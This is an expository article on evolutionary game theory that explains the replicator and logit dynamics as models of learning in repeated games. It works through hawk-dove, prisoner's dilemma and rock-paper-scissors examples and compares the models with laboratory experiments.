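# Replicator and logit dynamics as models of learning in repeated games, and their fit to laboratory data

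## Repeated play, population states and rules for switching

The replicator dynamic and the logit dynamic are two equations for how the mix of strategies in a group changes as its members play the same game repeatedly. Both belong to evolutionary game theory, which biologists founded in the 1970s to explain conflict between animals and economists later adopted to study learning. Under the replicator dynamic, a strategy's share grows in proportion to that share times its payoff advantage over the group's average. Biologists interpret this growth as breeding, while economists interpret it as copying. Under the logit dynamic, people occasionally reconsider their strategy and usually choose the one that currently has the highest payoff, with some random error. Economists have since paid volunteers to play such games in laboratories and recorded their choices, which can be compared with the equations'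 predictions.

### The stage game and its equilibria

The stage game is the single game that people play over and over. In the simplest kind, two players each pick a strategy from the same list, and a payoff matrix gives the earnings for every pair of choices. Hawk-dove is a standard example. Two animals contest a resource: a hawk fights for it, a dove only makes a display. Two doves share the resource, a hawk takes all of it from a dove, and two hawks risk injury. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, gave their laboratory subjects a version with these payoffs to the row player:

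| | Opponent plays hawk | Opponent plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0 | 15 |
| **Dove** | 3 | 9 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing alone. If one player picks hawk and the other dove, the hawk earns 15 and would get only 9 by switching, while the dove earns 3 and would get nothing by switching. This is an equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning that each player makes a single choice with certainty, and swapping the roles gives another. There is also an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player randomizes, picking hawk with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, hawk earns 15 × 1/3 = 5 on average and dove earns 3 × 2/3 + 9 × 1/3 = 5, so neither player can gain by switching. Both players do poorly in this equilibrium, since two doves would get 9 each. The definition of Nash equilibrium gives no basis for predicting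 which of the three equilibria will be played.

Here, "repeated" means that people play the same stage game many times and adjust as they go, whereas in much of economics a repeated game is one long game that players plan in advance, with promises and punishments that stretch over many rounds. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, names two assumptions behind the adjustment studied here. The first is inertia, which means that people only occasionally reconsider what they are doing. The second is myopia, which means that when they do reconsider, they respond to present conditions and do not forecast. Each assumption makes the other more plausible, because a strategy that does well now will probably keep doing well if everyone else changes slowly.

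Myopia is a far more sensible assumption for strangers than for two people who face each other every day. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, describe a large pool from which players draw a new anonymous opponent each period. A player is unlikely to meet the same opponent again for a long time, or even to meet someone who has met someone who played that opponent. Giving up money today to influence how an opponent plays later would therefore mostly benefit other people.

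### Population states and matching protocols

When many people play, we can track the population state x, which lists the share of the group using each strategy. The shares sum to one, so in hawk-dove the share s of hawks is enough to describe the state. A player who meets a random member of the group expects 15 − 15s from hawk and 9 − 6s from dove. These payoffs are equal at s = 2/3, which is also the probability of playing hawk in the mixed equilibrium. But nobody in the group has to randomize, because two-thirds of them can always play hawk while the rest always play dove. Oprea and colleagues trace this interpretation to Nash, who called it "mass action" in his dissertation.

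In a game with three strategies, such as rock-paper-scissors, the possible states of the group fill a triangle. Each corner stands for a group in which everyone plays the same strategy, each edge for a group in which one strategy is missing, and the centre for a group split into equal thirds. Play over time traces a path inside the triangle. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and half the group plays rock, 30 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors. Paper then averages 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, rock −0.1 and scissors −0.2. If people drift towards paper, scissors soon becomes the best choice, and then rock does, so the best choice moves from corner to corner around the triangle.

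The payoffs in a given state also depend on the matching protocol, the rule for who plays whom. In a one-group protocol, everyone draws opponents from the same pool. The experimenter can pair players at random each round or have each player face everyone else at once and earn the average payoff. Expected earnings are the same either way, but under random pairing actual earnings also depend on which opponent a player draws, so they are a noisier guide to how well a strategy does. In a two-group protocol, members of one group meet only members of the other. With fixed partners, the same two people play each other throughout, so myopic play can no longer be justified by the large, anonymous pool of opponents.

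Hawk-dove can have a different outcome when players are matched across two groups rather than within one, even with the same payoff matrix. Suppose that both groups start at two-thirds hawks and a few more members of the second group switch to hawk. Hawks in the first group now earn less than doves there, so their share falls. This makes hawk more profitable in the second group, where the hawk share rises further, until one group is all hawks and the other all doves. In a single group, the same increase in hawks reverses because the extra hawks lower the payoff to hawks in their own group.

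### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Biologists had a test for this sort of self-correction before they had an equation for how the population changes over time. A strategy, pure or mixed, is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if a group playing it earns more on average than newcomers who join and play any other strategy, provided that the newcomers are a small enough fraction of the resulting group. Both averages are measured in that combined group.

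The two-thirds mixture in one-group hawk-dove is an ESS. Suppose newcomers who always play hawk make up 3 per cent of the group. The overall hawk share rises from 66.7 to 67.7 per cent, so hawk now earns 4.85 and dove 4.94. The incumbents, who mix the two, average 4.88 against the newcomers' 4.85. Newcomers who always play dove do worse, earning 5.12 against the incumbents' 5.24. In rock-paper-scissors, *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 2007) explains, equal thirds is the only symmetric equilibrium whatever the payoffs for winning and losing. But it is an ESS only if a win adds more to a player's payoff than a loss subtracts. Suppose the newcomers all play rock. They tie with each other and earn nothing from those meetings, while an incumbent who meets one of them wins a third of the time, loses a third of the time and ties otherwise. If a loss subtracts more than a win adds, the incumbent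 loses on average and the newcomers gain ground, so that version of the game has no ESS.

### Revision protocols and the flow equation

The ESS test compares earnings at one moment, so a model of change over time also needs a rule for how people switch strategies. A revision protocol is a rule that gives, for each pair of strategies i and j, the rate ρᵢⱼ at which someone who now plays i switches to j, given the current state. Sandholm describes the process with alarm clocks. Each player's clock rings at random, independently of the others, and the player then switches with a probability that the protocol fixes. The protocol contains the model's psychological assumptions about what information people use, whether they copy others or compare the options for themselves, and how often they err.

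From there the equation is bookkeeping. In a short interval the users of strategy j who change to i number about xⱼρⱼᵢ, as a fraction of the group, per unit of time. Add these up over all the other strategies, subtract the people who leave i, and the result is

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼρⱼᵢ(x) − xᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ(x).

The first term is inflow and the second is outflow. Both the replicator and the logit dynamic come from this equation, with different rules substituted for ρ.

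A simple rule for one-group hawk-dove illustrates the equation. Players switch only to the better-paying strategy, at a rate per minute equal to a tenth of the payoff gap. Sandholm lists this kind of rule as the Smith dynamic.

| Share of hawks | Hawk earns | Dove earns | Inflow to hawk per minute | Outflow from hawk per minute | Net change per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 12.0 | 7.8 | 0.336 | 0 | +0.336 |
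| 0.40 | 9.0 | 6.6 | 0.144 | 0 | +0.144 |
| 0.67 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 0 | 0.189 | −0.189 |

In the second row the payoff gap is 2.4, so each dove switches to hawk at a rate of 0.24 per minute. Doves are 60 per cent of the group and no hawks switch, so the hawk share rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144 per minute. The hawk share rises towards two-thirds when it is below that level and falls towards it when above.

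Suppose that, besides following the rule above, every player switches to the other strategy by mistake at a rate of 0.05 per minute, whatever the payoffs are. At two-thirds hawks the payoffs are still equal, but there are twice as many hawks as doves to make mistakes, so about 0.033 of the group leaves hawk each minute and only 0.017 joins. The share of hawks falls until hawk's payoff advantage makes up the difference, at about 63 per cent. Play can therefore settle close to a Nash equilibrium but not at it. The rule without mistakes satisfies what Stephenson (2018), in *Coordination and Evolutionary Dynamics*, calls sign preservation, the assumption that players switch only from lower-payoff to higher-payoff strategies. The rule with mistakes violates this assumption, as does the logit dynamic.

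For a finite group, the flow equation describes only expected motion. Sandholm presents a theorem, which Kurtz proved in 1970, that over any fixed stretch of time a large enough group will almost certainly stay as close as one likes to the path that solves the equation. The theorem does not cover an infinite stretch of time. If every switch always has some chance of happening, a finite group will eventually visit every possible state. Most sessions run by Oprea and colleagues had 12 subjects, so one subject switching strategy moved the state of a one-group session by a twelfth. The researchers therefore use the equations to predict central tendencies rather than exact behaviour.

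### Where the two equations came from

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) in 1973. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, noticed that people were making claims about how populations behave away from an ESS without a systematic account of the motion. They derived an equation for it by assuming that each strategy's users multiply at a rate equal to their payoff, though they allowed that individuals might switch to successful strategies instead of breeding. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund later named it the replicator dynamic. The logit dynamic comes from economics. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, studied players on a lattice who respond to their neighbours, in some versions with random error. Stephenson credits the dynamic itself to Drew Fudenberg and David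 Levine's 1998 book *The Theory of Learning in Games*.

### What a dynamic adds to an equilibrium

A dynamic describes the path a population takes toward or away from an equilibrium point, and how fast it moves. Under the error-free rule in the table, a group that starts at 40 per cent hawks needs about three and a quarter minutes to reach 60 per cent, and would need half that if people switched twice as readily. Laboratory experiments can test this predicted time, which Nash equilibrium does not provide.

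The path reveals more about the switching rule in some games than in others. With one group and two strategies, the state can only go up or down, so all rules that move people towards higher payoffs give the same direction and differ only in speed. Sandholm points out that with three strategies, incentives no longer fix the direction, which also depends on how people revise. In rock-paper-scissors with equal stakes, the replicator dynamic moves the state around the centre in closed loops for ever, while the logit dynamic moves it into the centre from any starting point.

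The ESS test only partly settles whether play comes to rest. Taylor and Jonker proved that an ESS attracts nearby states under their equation, apart from degenerate cases, but they also built a three-strategy game with an equilibrium that attracts nearby states and is not an ESS. In that game, a small group of newcomers who play the first two strategies in the ratio 18 to 17 earns more on average than the incumbents. Against the group itself, however, newcomers who play the second strategy earn about twice as much as those who play the first. The second strategy therefore spreads faster, the group loses its 18-to-17 mix, and the state spirals back to the equilibrium. The newcomers would have to share their earnings to profit from their advantage, and the model does not allow this.

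Stephenson designed an experiment around a gap of this kind. Attackers and defenders each choose one of two targets. Attackers want the target that defenders have left open, defenders want the one under attack, and members of each side also earn a reward for choosing the same target as others on their side. Stephenson set this reward at zero, weak or strong. All three versions have the same single Nash equilibrium, an even split on both sides, and the usual tests of evolutionary stability classify it as unstable in both the weak and the strong version. The dynamics, however, predict different behaviour in these two versions. Under the best-response dynamic, in which the state always moves towards the strategy with the highest current payoff, play settles if the reward is zero and otherwise enters a limit cycle, a repeating closed loop, with wider swings when the reward is strong. Under the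 logit dynamic, play still settles when the reward is weak enough and cycles only when it is strong.

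## The replicator equation: copying and reinforcement

Suppose strategy i earns uᵢ(x) when the group is in state x, and the whole group averages ū(x) = Σⱼ xⱼuⱼ(x). The replicator equation for one group is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [uᵢ(x) − ū(x)].

Dividing both sides by xᵢ shows that a strategy's proportional growth rate equals its payoff advantage over the average. In hawk-dove with 40 per cent hawks, hawk earns 9, dove earns 6.6 and the average is 7.56. The hawk share therefore rises at a rate of 0.4 × (9 − 7.56) = 0.576. The unit of time depends on how often people revise their strategies and how strongly they respond to payoffs, neither of which the equation specifies.

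With two groups, in states x and y and with payoff matrices A and B, there is an equation for each:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy]  and  dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ [(Bx)ⱼ − yᵀBx].

Here (Ay)ᵢ is what strategy i earns on average against members of the second group, and xᵀAy is the first group's average payoff.

### Copying a better-paid player

Suppose that a player whose clock rings looks at a randomly chosen member of the group. If that person's strategy pays more, the player copies it with a probability proportional to the payoff gap, and otherwise changes nothing. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, attribute this rule to Helbing and call it pairwise proportional imitation. The switching rate from i to j is

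ρᵢⱼ = xⱼ [uⱼ − uᵢ]₊,

where xⱼ is the chance of meeting someone who plays j, and the subscript + means that a negative gap counts as zero.

Substituting this rate into the flow equation gives an inflow to strategy i of Σⱼ xⱼxᵢ[uᵢ − uⱼ]₊ and an outflow of xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ[uⱼ − uᵢ]₊. For each j, at most one of the two brackets is positive, and in either case the inflow from j minus the outflow to j is xᵢxⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ). Summing over j gives xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ), which equals xᵢ(uᵢ − ū) because the shares sum to one. This is the replicator equation.

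The factor xⱼ distinguishes copying from the Smith dynamic, in which players compare the strategies directly and don't need another player to copy. The table uses a rate of one tenth of the payoff gap per minute for both rules.

| Share of hawks | Hawk's payoff advantage | Net change per minute, direct comparison | Net change per minute, copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.91 | +0.585 | +0.006 |
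| 0.20 | 4.20 | +0.336 | +0.067 |
| 0.40 | 2.40 | +0.144 | +0.058 |
| 0.90 | −2.10 | −0.189 | −0.019 |

When hawks make up 1 per cent of the population, their payoff advantage is the largest in the table, but doves rarely meet a hawk to copy, so the hawk share grows a hundred times more slowly than under direct comparison.

So far players have compared average payoffs, which they may not know. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, derives the same equation for players who compare only their earnings from a single round. A player copies someone who earned more with a probability equal to the gap in their earnings divided by the largest possible gap between users of different strategies. In hawk-dove the largest gap is 12, between a hawk who earned 15 and a dove who earned 3. With 40 per cent hawks, doves who see a hawk with higher earnings switch at a rate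 of 0.101, and hawks who have just been in a fight switch at a rate of 0.053. The difference, 0.048, is the replicator rate of 0.576 divided by 12. About a third of all switches are to dove, even though dove pays less on average, so switches to a lower-paying strategy in laboratory data do not rule out copying.

This works because the copying probability is proportional to the gap, which lets good and bad luck average out. Fontanari points out that a non-linear rule does not lead to the replicator equation. Suppose, for example, that players copy anyone who earned more in the last round, by whatever margin. A hawk has earned more than every dove if it met a dove, and less than every dove if it met another hawk. Hawks then spread only while more than half of them are meeting doves, so the group settles at one-half hawks instead of two-thirds.

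### Reinforcing what has paid

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, derived the equation in another way, with players who never observe anyone else. They started from a learning model by the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller, in which a player adjusts a list of choice probabilities p after every round. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes out the version that leads to the replicator equation, the Cross learning rule. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After playing i and receiving u, the player raises pᵢ by αu(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pⱼ by αupⱼ, where α is a small number. This moves the player a fraction αu of the way towards always choosing i.

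Any positive payoff makes the chosen strategy more likely, even a poor one. Better strategies gain because they earn larger boosts. Suppose strategy A pays 0.8, strategy B pays 0.4, the player is equally likely to choose either, and α is 0.1. Choosing A raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.54, while choosing B lowers it to 0.48. The average is 0.51, a gain of 0.01. In general, the expected change in pᵢ is

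pᵢ · αuᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼ · αuⱼpᵢ = αpᵢ [uᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ],

which is α times the right-hand side of the replicator equation, with one person's probabilities in place of a group's shares. Two fixed partners who both learn this way follow the two-group equation on average. Börgers and Sarin found that the match holds only under certain conditions. Outside them a second effect enters, probability matching, which is the tendency to choose each option about as often as it succeeds.

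If α is small enough, the approximation is good over any fixed stretch of time, measured in units of 1/α rounds. At α = 0.01, one unit is 100 rounds. Over an unlimited stretch, the approximation can fail completely. Ianni (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and the Power Law of Practice*, notes that in any game Börgers and Sarin's learners end up playing a pure strategy with probability one, and that this strategy may be a bad one. In matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, the replicator equation cycles for ever, but these learners eventually stop varying their choices because a strategy with a probability near one gets nearly all the reinforcement.

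Reinforcement learning matches the replicator equation better in the long run if learning slows with experience. In Ianni's model, each player draws a coloured ball from an urn, plays the strategy of that colour, and adds as many balls of the same colour as the payoff received. As the urn fills, each new payoff changes the mix of colours less. Ianni proves that near a strict Nash equilibrium, where any player who switched alone would earn less, the probability that play stays close to the replicator path forever approaches one as experience accumulates.

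Large steps are a problem for copying too. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos studied a game with two strategies, each with a payoff that falls as more people use it. The replicator equation always leads to this game's equilibrium, but people who copy in large steps can overshoot it. Depending on where the equilibrium lies, the group may still settle, swing back and forth, or move chaotically, with paths that repeatedly come together and drift apart. The equation is therefore more reliable for sessions where a few people revise at a time than for those where everyone revises at once.

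### Unused and dominated strategies

If xᵢ is zero, the right-hand side of the equation is zero, so xᵢ stays at zero. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) therefore requires every strategy to be in use at the start. Both derivations explain this, since nobody can copy a strategy that no one plays and a player cannot be rewarded for a choice never made. A group of only doves stays that way forever, although a single hawk would earn 15 against their 9. The equation therefore has rest points that are not Nash equilibria, and an experimenter testing it must make sure that all strategies are present at the start.

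Subtracting the growth rates of two strategies removes the average and leaves

d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = uᵢ − uⱼ.

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more against everything the opponents might do. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of its share to the better strategy's share shrinks at least exponentially. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, list the elimination of such strategies among the equation's properties. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, cooperating might earn 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while defecting earns 5 and 1. Defecting is always better by at least 1, so after five units of time the ratio of cooperators to defectors has fallen by a factor of at least e⁵, or about 148.

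Copying better-paid people does not guarantee that a dominated strategy will be eliminated, because the details of who gets copied also matter. Copying rules that favour rare strategies can keep a dominated strategy in use at a substantial share, according to work by Mertikopoulos and Viossat cited in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré, 2026).

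### Adding a constant to every payoff

Adding the same amount to all payoffs raises uᵢ and ū equally, so the equation does not change. An experimenter could therefore pay everyone a flat bonus each round without affecting the predicted path or its speed. Adding a different constant to each column of the matrix, one for each strategy the opponent might play, also leaves the equation unchanged. Doubling all payoffs makes the state follow the same path twice as fast.

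In Maynard Smith's version of the equation, the constant matters:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [uᵢ(x) − ū(x)] / ū(x).

This payoff-adjusted form comes from models of animals that breed in separate generations. If payoffs are numbers of offspring, the average payoff ū is positive, and offspring replace their parents, then strategy i makes up xᵢuᵢ/ū of the next generation. Subtracting its current share xᵢ gives the right-hand side. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos describe a related model in which parents survive. Over a generation of length δ, the share of strategy i changes by δxᵢ(uᵢ − ū)/(1 + δū), so the adjustment has less effect as generations get shorter.

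At 40 per cent hawks, the adjusted equation gives a rate of 0.576/7.56 = 0.076. If everyone also receives a bonus of 100, the rate drops to 0.576/107.56 = 0.005. In a single group, play follows the same path more slowly. With two groups the path can change, because each group's equation has its own average in the denominator. In matching pennies, the ordinary equation gives closed loops. The adjusted equation slows the group that is currently winning, which is moving away from an even split, and speeds up the losing group, which is moving back towards one. Play therefore spirals into the equilibrium, and a larger bonus weakens this pull.

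### The equation as Bayesian updating

The formula for the ratio of two shares resembles Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the new evidence's probabilities under each. In October 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that for the match to be exact, each strategy must represent a prediction about the opponent, with payoffs equal to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities. A constant may first be added to any column of the payoff matrix, since this does not affect how the shares change.

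Hawk-dove passes this test. After the right constants are added, hawk corresponds to the hypothesis that the opponent plays dove 95 per cent of the time, and dove to the hypothesis that the opponent plays hawk 99.8 per cent of the time. The prisoner's dilemma fails because defecting has the higher payoff in both columns. Its predicted probabilities would both have to be higher than those for cooperating, which is impossible when each set must sum to one. For a player with two distinct strategies, the reading is possible if and only if neither weakly dominates the other. With three or more, the absence of dominance is necessary but not sufficient. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the counterexample of a matrix with rows (0, 2, 1), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), in which no strategy is dominated but no set of predictions fits. This reading does not change the equation's predictions.

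### Spirals in two rock-paper-scissors games

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) had human subjects play two games with the same equilibrium, which is unstable in one (Ua) and stable in the other (S).

| Own choice | Ua: against rock | Ua: against paper | Ua: against scissors | S: against rock | S: against paper | S: against scissors |
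|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 60 | 0 | 66 | 36 | 24 | 66 |
| **Paper** | 72 | 60 | 30 | 96 | 36 | 30 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 72 | 60 | 24 | 96 | 36 |

In both games, the equilibrium is x* = (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), where a quarter of the group plays rock, a quarter paper and half scissors, and every strategy earns 48. In Ua, a win earns 6 or 12 more than a tie, and a loss earns 30 or 60 less. In S, a win earns 30 or 60 more than a tie, and a loss earns 6 or 12 less.

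To see what happens near x*, let z be a small departure from it, with entries that sum to zero. If B is the payoff matrix, payoffs change by Bz, and to a first approximation

dz/dt = R(x*)Bz, where R(x*) = diag(x*) − x*x*ᵀ.

The diagonal part multiplies each strategy's payoff change by its share, and the other part subtracts the change in the group average. At this equilibrium R(x*) is 1/16 times the matrix with rows (3, −1, −2), (−1, 3, −2) and (−2, −2, 4).

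For example, if one per cent of the group moves from paper to rock in Ua, payoffs change by 0.60 for rock, 0.12 for paper and −0.72 for scissors, and the group average changes by −0.18. Relative to the average, rock gains 0.78, paper gains 0.30 and scissors loses 0.54. Multiplying these by the shares gives the shares' rates of change, which are 0.195, 0.075 and −0.270. Rock, already too common, becomes more common, and paper starts to recover.

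The full products are:

| Game | First row of R(x*)B | Second row | Third row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ua | (6.75, −12.75, 3) | (9.75, 2.25, −6) | (−16.5, 10.5, 3) |
| S | (−2.25, −9.75, 6) | (12.75, −6.75, −3) | (−10.5, 16.5, −3) |

An eigenvalue of such a matrix is a number λ for which some departure z satisfies R(x*)Bz = λz, so that z evolves as e^(λt). Every column sums to zero, so one eigenvalue is zero. Its eigenvector is x*, whose entries sum to one rather than zero, so no movement inside the triangle follows it. For Ua, the other two eigenvalues sum to 12, the sum of the diagonal, and their product is 279. They therefore solve λ² − 12λ + 279 = 0, which gives 6 ± 9√3 i. For S, the diagonal sums to −12 and the product is again 279, which gives −6 ± 9√3 i.

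The imaginary part, which sets the speed of rotation, is about 15.6 in both games, so one turn around the equilibrium takes 2π/15.6, or about 0.40 units of time. The real part determines whether the spiral widens. It is positive in Ua, where the distance from equilibrium grows about elevenfold with each turn, and negative in S, where the distance shrinks to about an eleventh. If people copied a hundred times less readily, a turn would take 40 units, but the distance would change by the same factor per turn.

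Stability also depends on the matching protocol. If members of one group played only members of another, the eigenvalues would be those above and their negatives. S would then have outward spirals too, so the equilibrium that attracts play with one group would be unstable with two.

Zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, where a win adds exactly what a loss subtracts, lies between the two games. Its eigenvalues have a real part of zero, so they don't determine the outcome, but the product of the three shares does. The logarithm of this product changes at a rate of u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − 3ū. Here the three payoffs sum to zero in every state and the average is also zero, so the product never changes and each path is a closed loop. The paths no longer close when players update in discrete steps. Garrido-Merchán simulated two players using multiplicative weights, a learning rule that approaches the replicator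 equation as its steps shrink. With a step size of 0.1, play drifted outwards, and after 2,000 steps the first player's probability of choosing rock had fallen from 0.40 to 0.14.

A similar product, the rock share times the paper share times the square of the scissors share, shows where the group ends up in Ua. If a and b are the departures of rock and paper from their equilibrium shares, the logarithm of this product changes at a rate of −4(54a² + 24ab + 18b²). This is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium, so the product keeps falling towards zero, which it equals only on the edge of the triangle. In S the rate is 4(18a² + 24ab + 54b²), and the product rises until the group reaches the equilibrium. Wang, Chen and Wang (2016) plot paths with the same shapes in *Testability of evolutionary game dynamics based on experimental economics data*, outward to the edge in Ua and inward in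 S.

For Ua, the replicator equation therefore predicts the widest cycles that the triangle allows. Play passes close to one corner after another and stays longer each time, because by then hardly anyone is using the strategy that would do best, so there is almost no one to copy it from. In a small group of people who choose pure strategies, one of the three strategies would soon disappear, and copying alone could never bring it back.

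## The logit equation: noisy choice of what pays best

Under the logit dynamic a vanished strategy soon returns, because people choose from the full list of strategies and don't need anyone to copy. The equation for strategy i is

dxᵢ/dt = a[Lᵢ(x) − xᵢ], where Lᵢ(x) = exp(λuᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ(x)).

Here a is the rate at which each person revises, and Lᵢ is the chance that someone who revises picks strategy i. The precision λ sets how sharply this chance responds to payoffs and has units of 1/payoff. Many papers use the noise level η = 1/λ instead. The revision protocol is ρᵢⱼ = aLⱼ(x), which does not depend on the person's current strategy i. If we count people who pick their old strategy again, the inflow to i is aLᵢ and the outflow is axᵢ, and their difference gives the equation.

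In hawk-dove with 40 per cent hawks, hawk earns 2.4 more than dove. At λ = 1 the odds of picking hawk are e^2.4 to 1, or about 11 to 1, so 92 per cent of the people who revise pick hawk. If a is 1, the hawk share rises at a rate of 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52. The other 8 per cent pick dove even though it pays less, which violates sign preservation. About 6 per cent of all switches are from hawk to dove, compared with 29 per cent at λ = 0.2.

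### Where the choice rule comes from

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005), in *Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, derive noisy choice from errors in assessing payoffs. When a player's clock rings, the player assesses the current payoff of every strategy, but a fresh random shock distorts each assessment. The player then picks the strategy that looks best. The shocks may be small, random influences on behaviour, or large, for instance when people like variety as much as money.

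The logit formula follows if the shocks are independent and each falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−λt−γ)), where γ ≈ 0.577 makes the average shock zero. For strategy i to be chosen with an assessment of v, all the other assessments must be below v. Multiplying the probabilities and adding up over every possible v gives

∫ λe^(−λ(v−uᵢ)−γ) exp(−Se^(−λv−γ)) dv = e^(λuᵢ)/S, where S = Σⱼ e^(λuⱼ).

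This is Lᵢ. The standard deviation of the shocks is about 1.28/λ, so at a precision of λ = 0.2 the typical error is about 6 payoff units.

The same rule follows if people assess payoffs correctly but find precise choice costly. Suppose a player chooses probabilities p to maximize

Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ − (1/λ) Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

The second term is a penalty that is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. At the maximum, uᵢ − (1/λ) ln pᵢ is the same for every strategy, so pᵢ is proportional to e^(λuᵢ). Hofbauer and Sandholm had proved earlier that every choice rule based on random shocks of this general kind has an equivalent penalty. Choice frequencies alone therefore can't show whether people misjudge payoffs or whether choosing precisely takes them effort.

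Adding the same bonus to every payoff has no effect on logit choice, because the odds depend only on payoff differences. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, provided that λ itself does not change with the payoffs. Yoshioka and Tanaka (2026), in *Nonexchangeable logit dynamics with cost constraints*, instead study players who have a fixed limit on how precisely they can choose, and whose λ varies with the state. Doubling every payoff would not change these players' choice probabilities, since the same probabilities would still be the best ones within the limit.

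### From uniform play to best response

As λ approaches zero, people choose each of n strategies with probability 1/n, whatever the payoffs. As λ grows, the chance of picking the best-paying strategy approaches one and the equation becomes the best-response dynamic,

dx/dt = a[b(x) − x],

where b(x) is the state in which everyone plays the best-paying strategy. If several strategies tie, b(x) can be any mixture of them. The table shows how hawk-dove changes between these limits.

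| Precision λ | Chance of picking hawk when 40 per cent are hawks | Share of hawks at rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 0.618 | 0.552 |
| 1 | 0.917 | 0.615 |
| 5 | nearly 1 | 0.653 |
| Best-response limit | 1 | 0.667 |

The best-response dynamic assumes a lot about how people behave. When two strategies have nearly equal payoffs, a tiny change in the state can reverse everyone's choice. Hofbauer and Sandholm give this as one reason to prefer the noisy version, in which the probability of each choice changes smoothly.

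### Logit equilibria

A logit equilibrium is a rest point of the equation, where Lᵢ(x) = xᵢ for every strategy i. It generally differs from a Nash equilibrium. In hawk-dove, the logit equilibrium has fewer than two-thirds hawks, for the same reason as under the earlier rule with random mistakes.

Osawa (2026) explains in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* that a logit equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of a modified game, in which each strategy earns a bonus of −(1/λ) ln xᵢ. The bonus is larger for rarer strategies and rises without limit as a strategy's share xᵢ approaches zero, so no strategy ever disappears. The distance from Nash behaviour is still limited. Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma (2026) show in *Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* that at a logit equilibrium with n strategies, the best strategy beats the group's average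 payoff by at most ln(n)/λ.

Dominated strategies survive for the same reason. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the logit dynamic comes to rest with about 23 per cent of the group cooperating when λ = 1 and about 0.6 per cent when λ = 5. These players cooperate by mistake, since defecting always pays more.

Noise also keeps two groups playing hawk-dove from splitting into one group of all hawks and one of all doves. At λ = 1 the logit dynamic settles at 99.6 per cent hawks in one group and 4.9 per cent in the other. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017) used noisy best response to predict that the split would be incomplete and that there would be fewer hawks when matching is close to one-group, and they found both effects in their data.

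### Which equilibrium play reaches

Osawa's example of a coordination game gives each player 2 if both choose the first strategy, 1 if both choose the second and 0 otherwise. In its Nash equilibria, none, one-third or all of the group choose the first strategy. Under the replicator equation, a group that starts below one-third moves towards the second strategy. Under the logit dynamic, this happens only if people choose precisely enough. When λ is below about 3.1, there is a single logit equilibrium, with most people on the first strategy, and every starting point leads to it. Above that value, there are two more logit equilibria, and one of them is stable, with nearly everyone on the second strategy.

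Mathematicians call the appearance of a pair of rest points a fold bifurcation. In *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics*, Hommes and Ochea (2012) found a fold bifurcation in a three-strategy game and showed that the replicator dynamic cannot have one.

So far, players have known the exact state of the group. Osawa lets them observe only k random opponents, estimate payoffs from that sample and then choose by the logit rule. When players sample two opponents in this coordination game, the dynamic has a single rest point at every precision λ, and that point approaches full use of the first strategy as λ grows. This happens because one user of the first strategy in a sample of two is enough to make it look better. Precise players who know the whole state could stay with the second strategy indefinitely. Sampling can therefore move a group to a different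 equilibrium, and anyone who estimates λ without accounting for it would mistake limited information for imprecise choice.

### The equation and the finite group

In a finite group, logit revision produces a Markov chain, a random process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Osawa notes that Blume's lattice model and a 2010 model by the economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Nick Netzer are both of this type.

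The Markov chain and the differential equation can give different long-run predictions. Consider 12 people in the coordination game who all start on the second strategy and each revise once per unit of time on average. At λ = 5, the differential equation predicts that they stay near the second-strategy equilibrium forever. In the Markov chain, enough of them eventually choose the first strategy by mistake at about the same time that the group crosses to the other equilibrium. This takes about 435 time units on average at λ = 5 and about 65 million at λ = 10.

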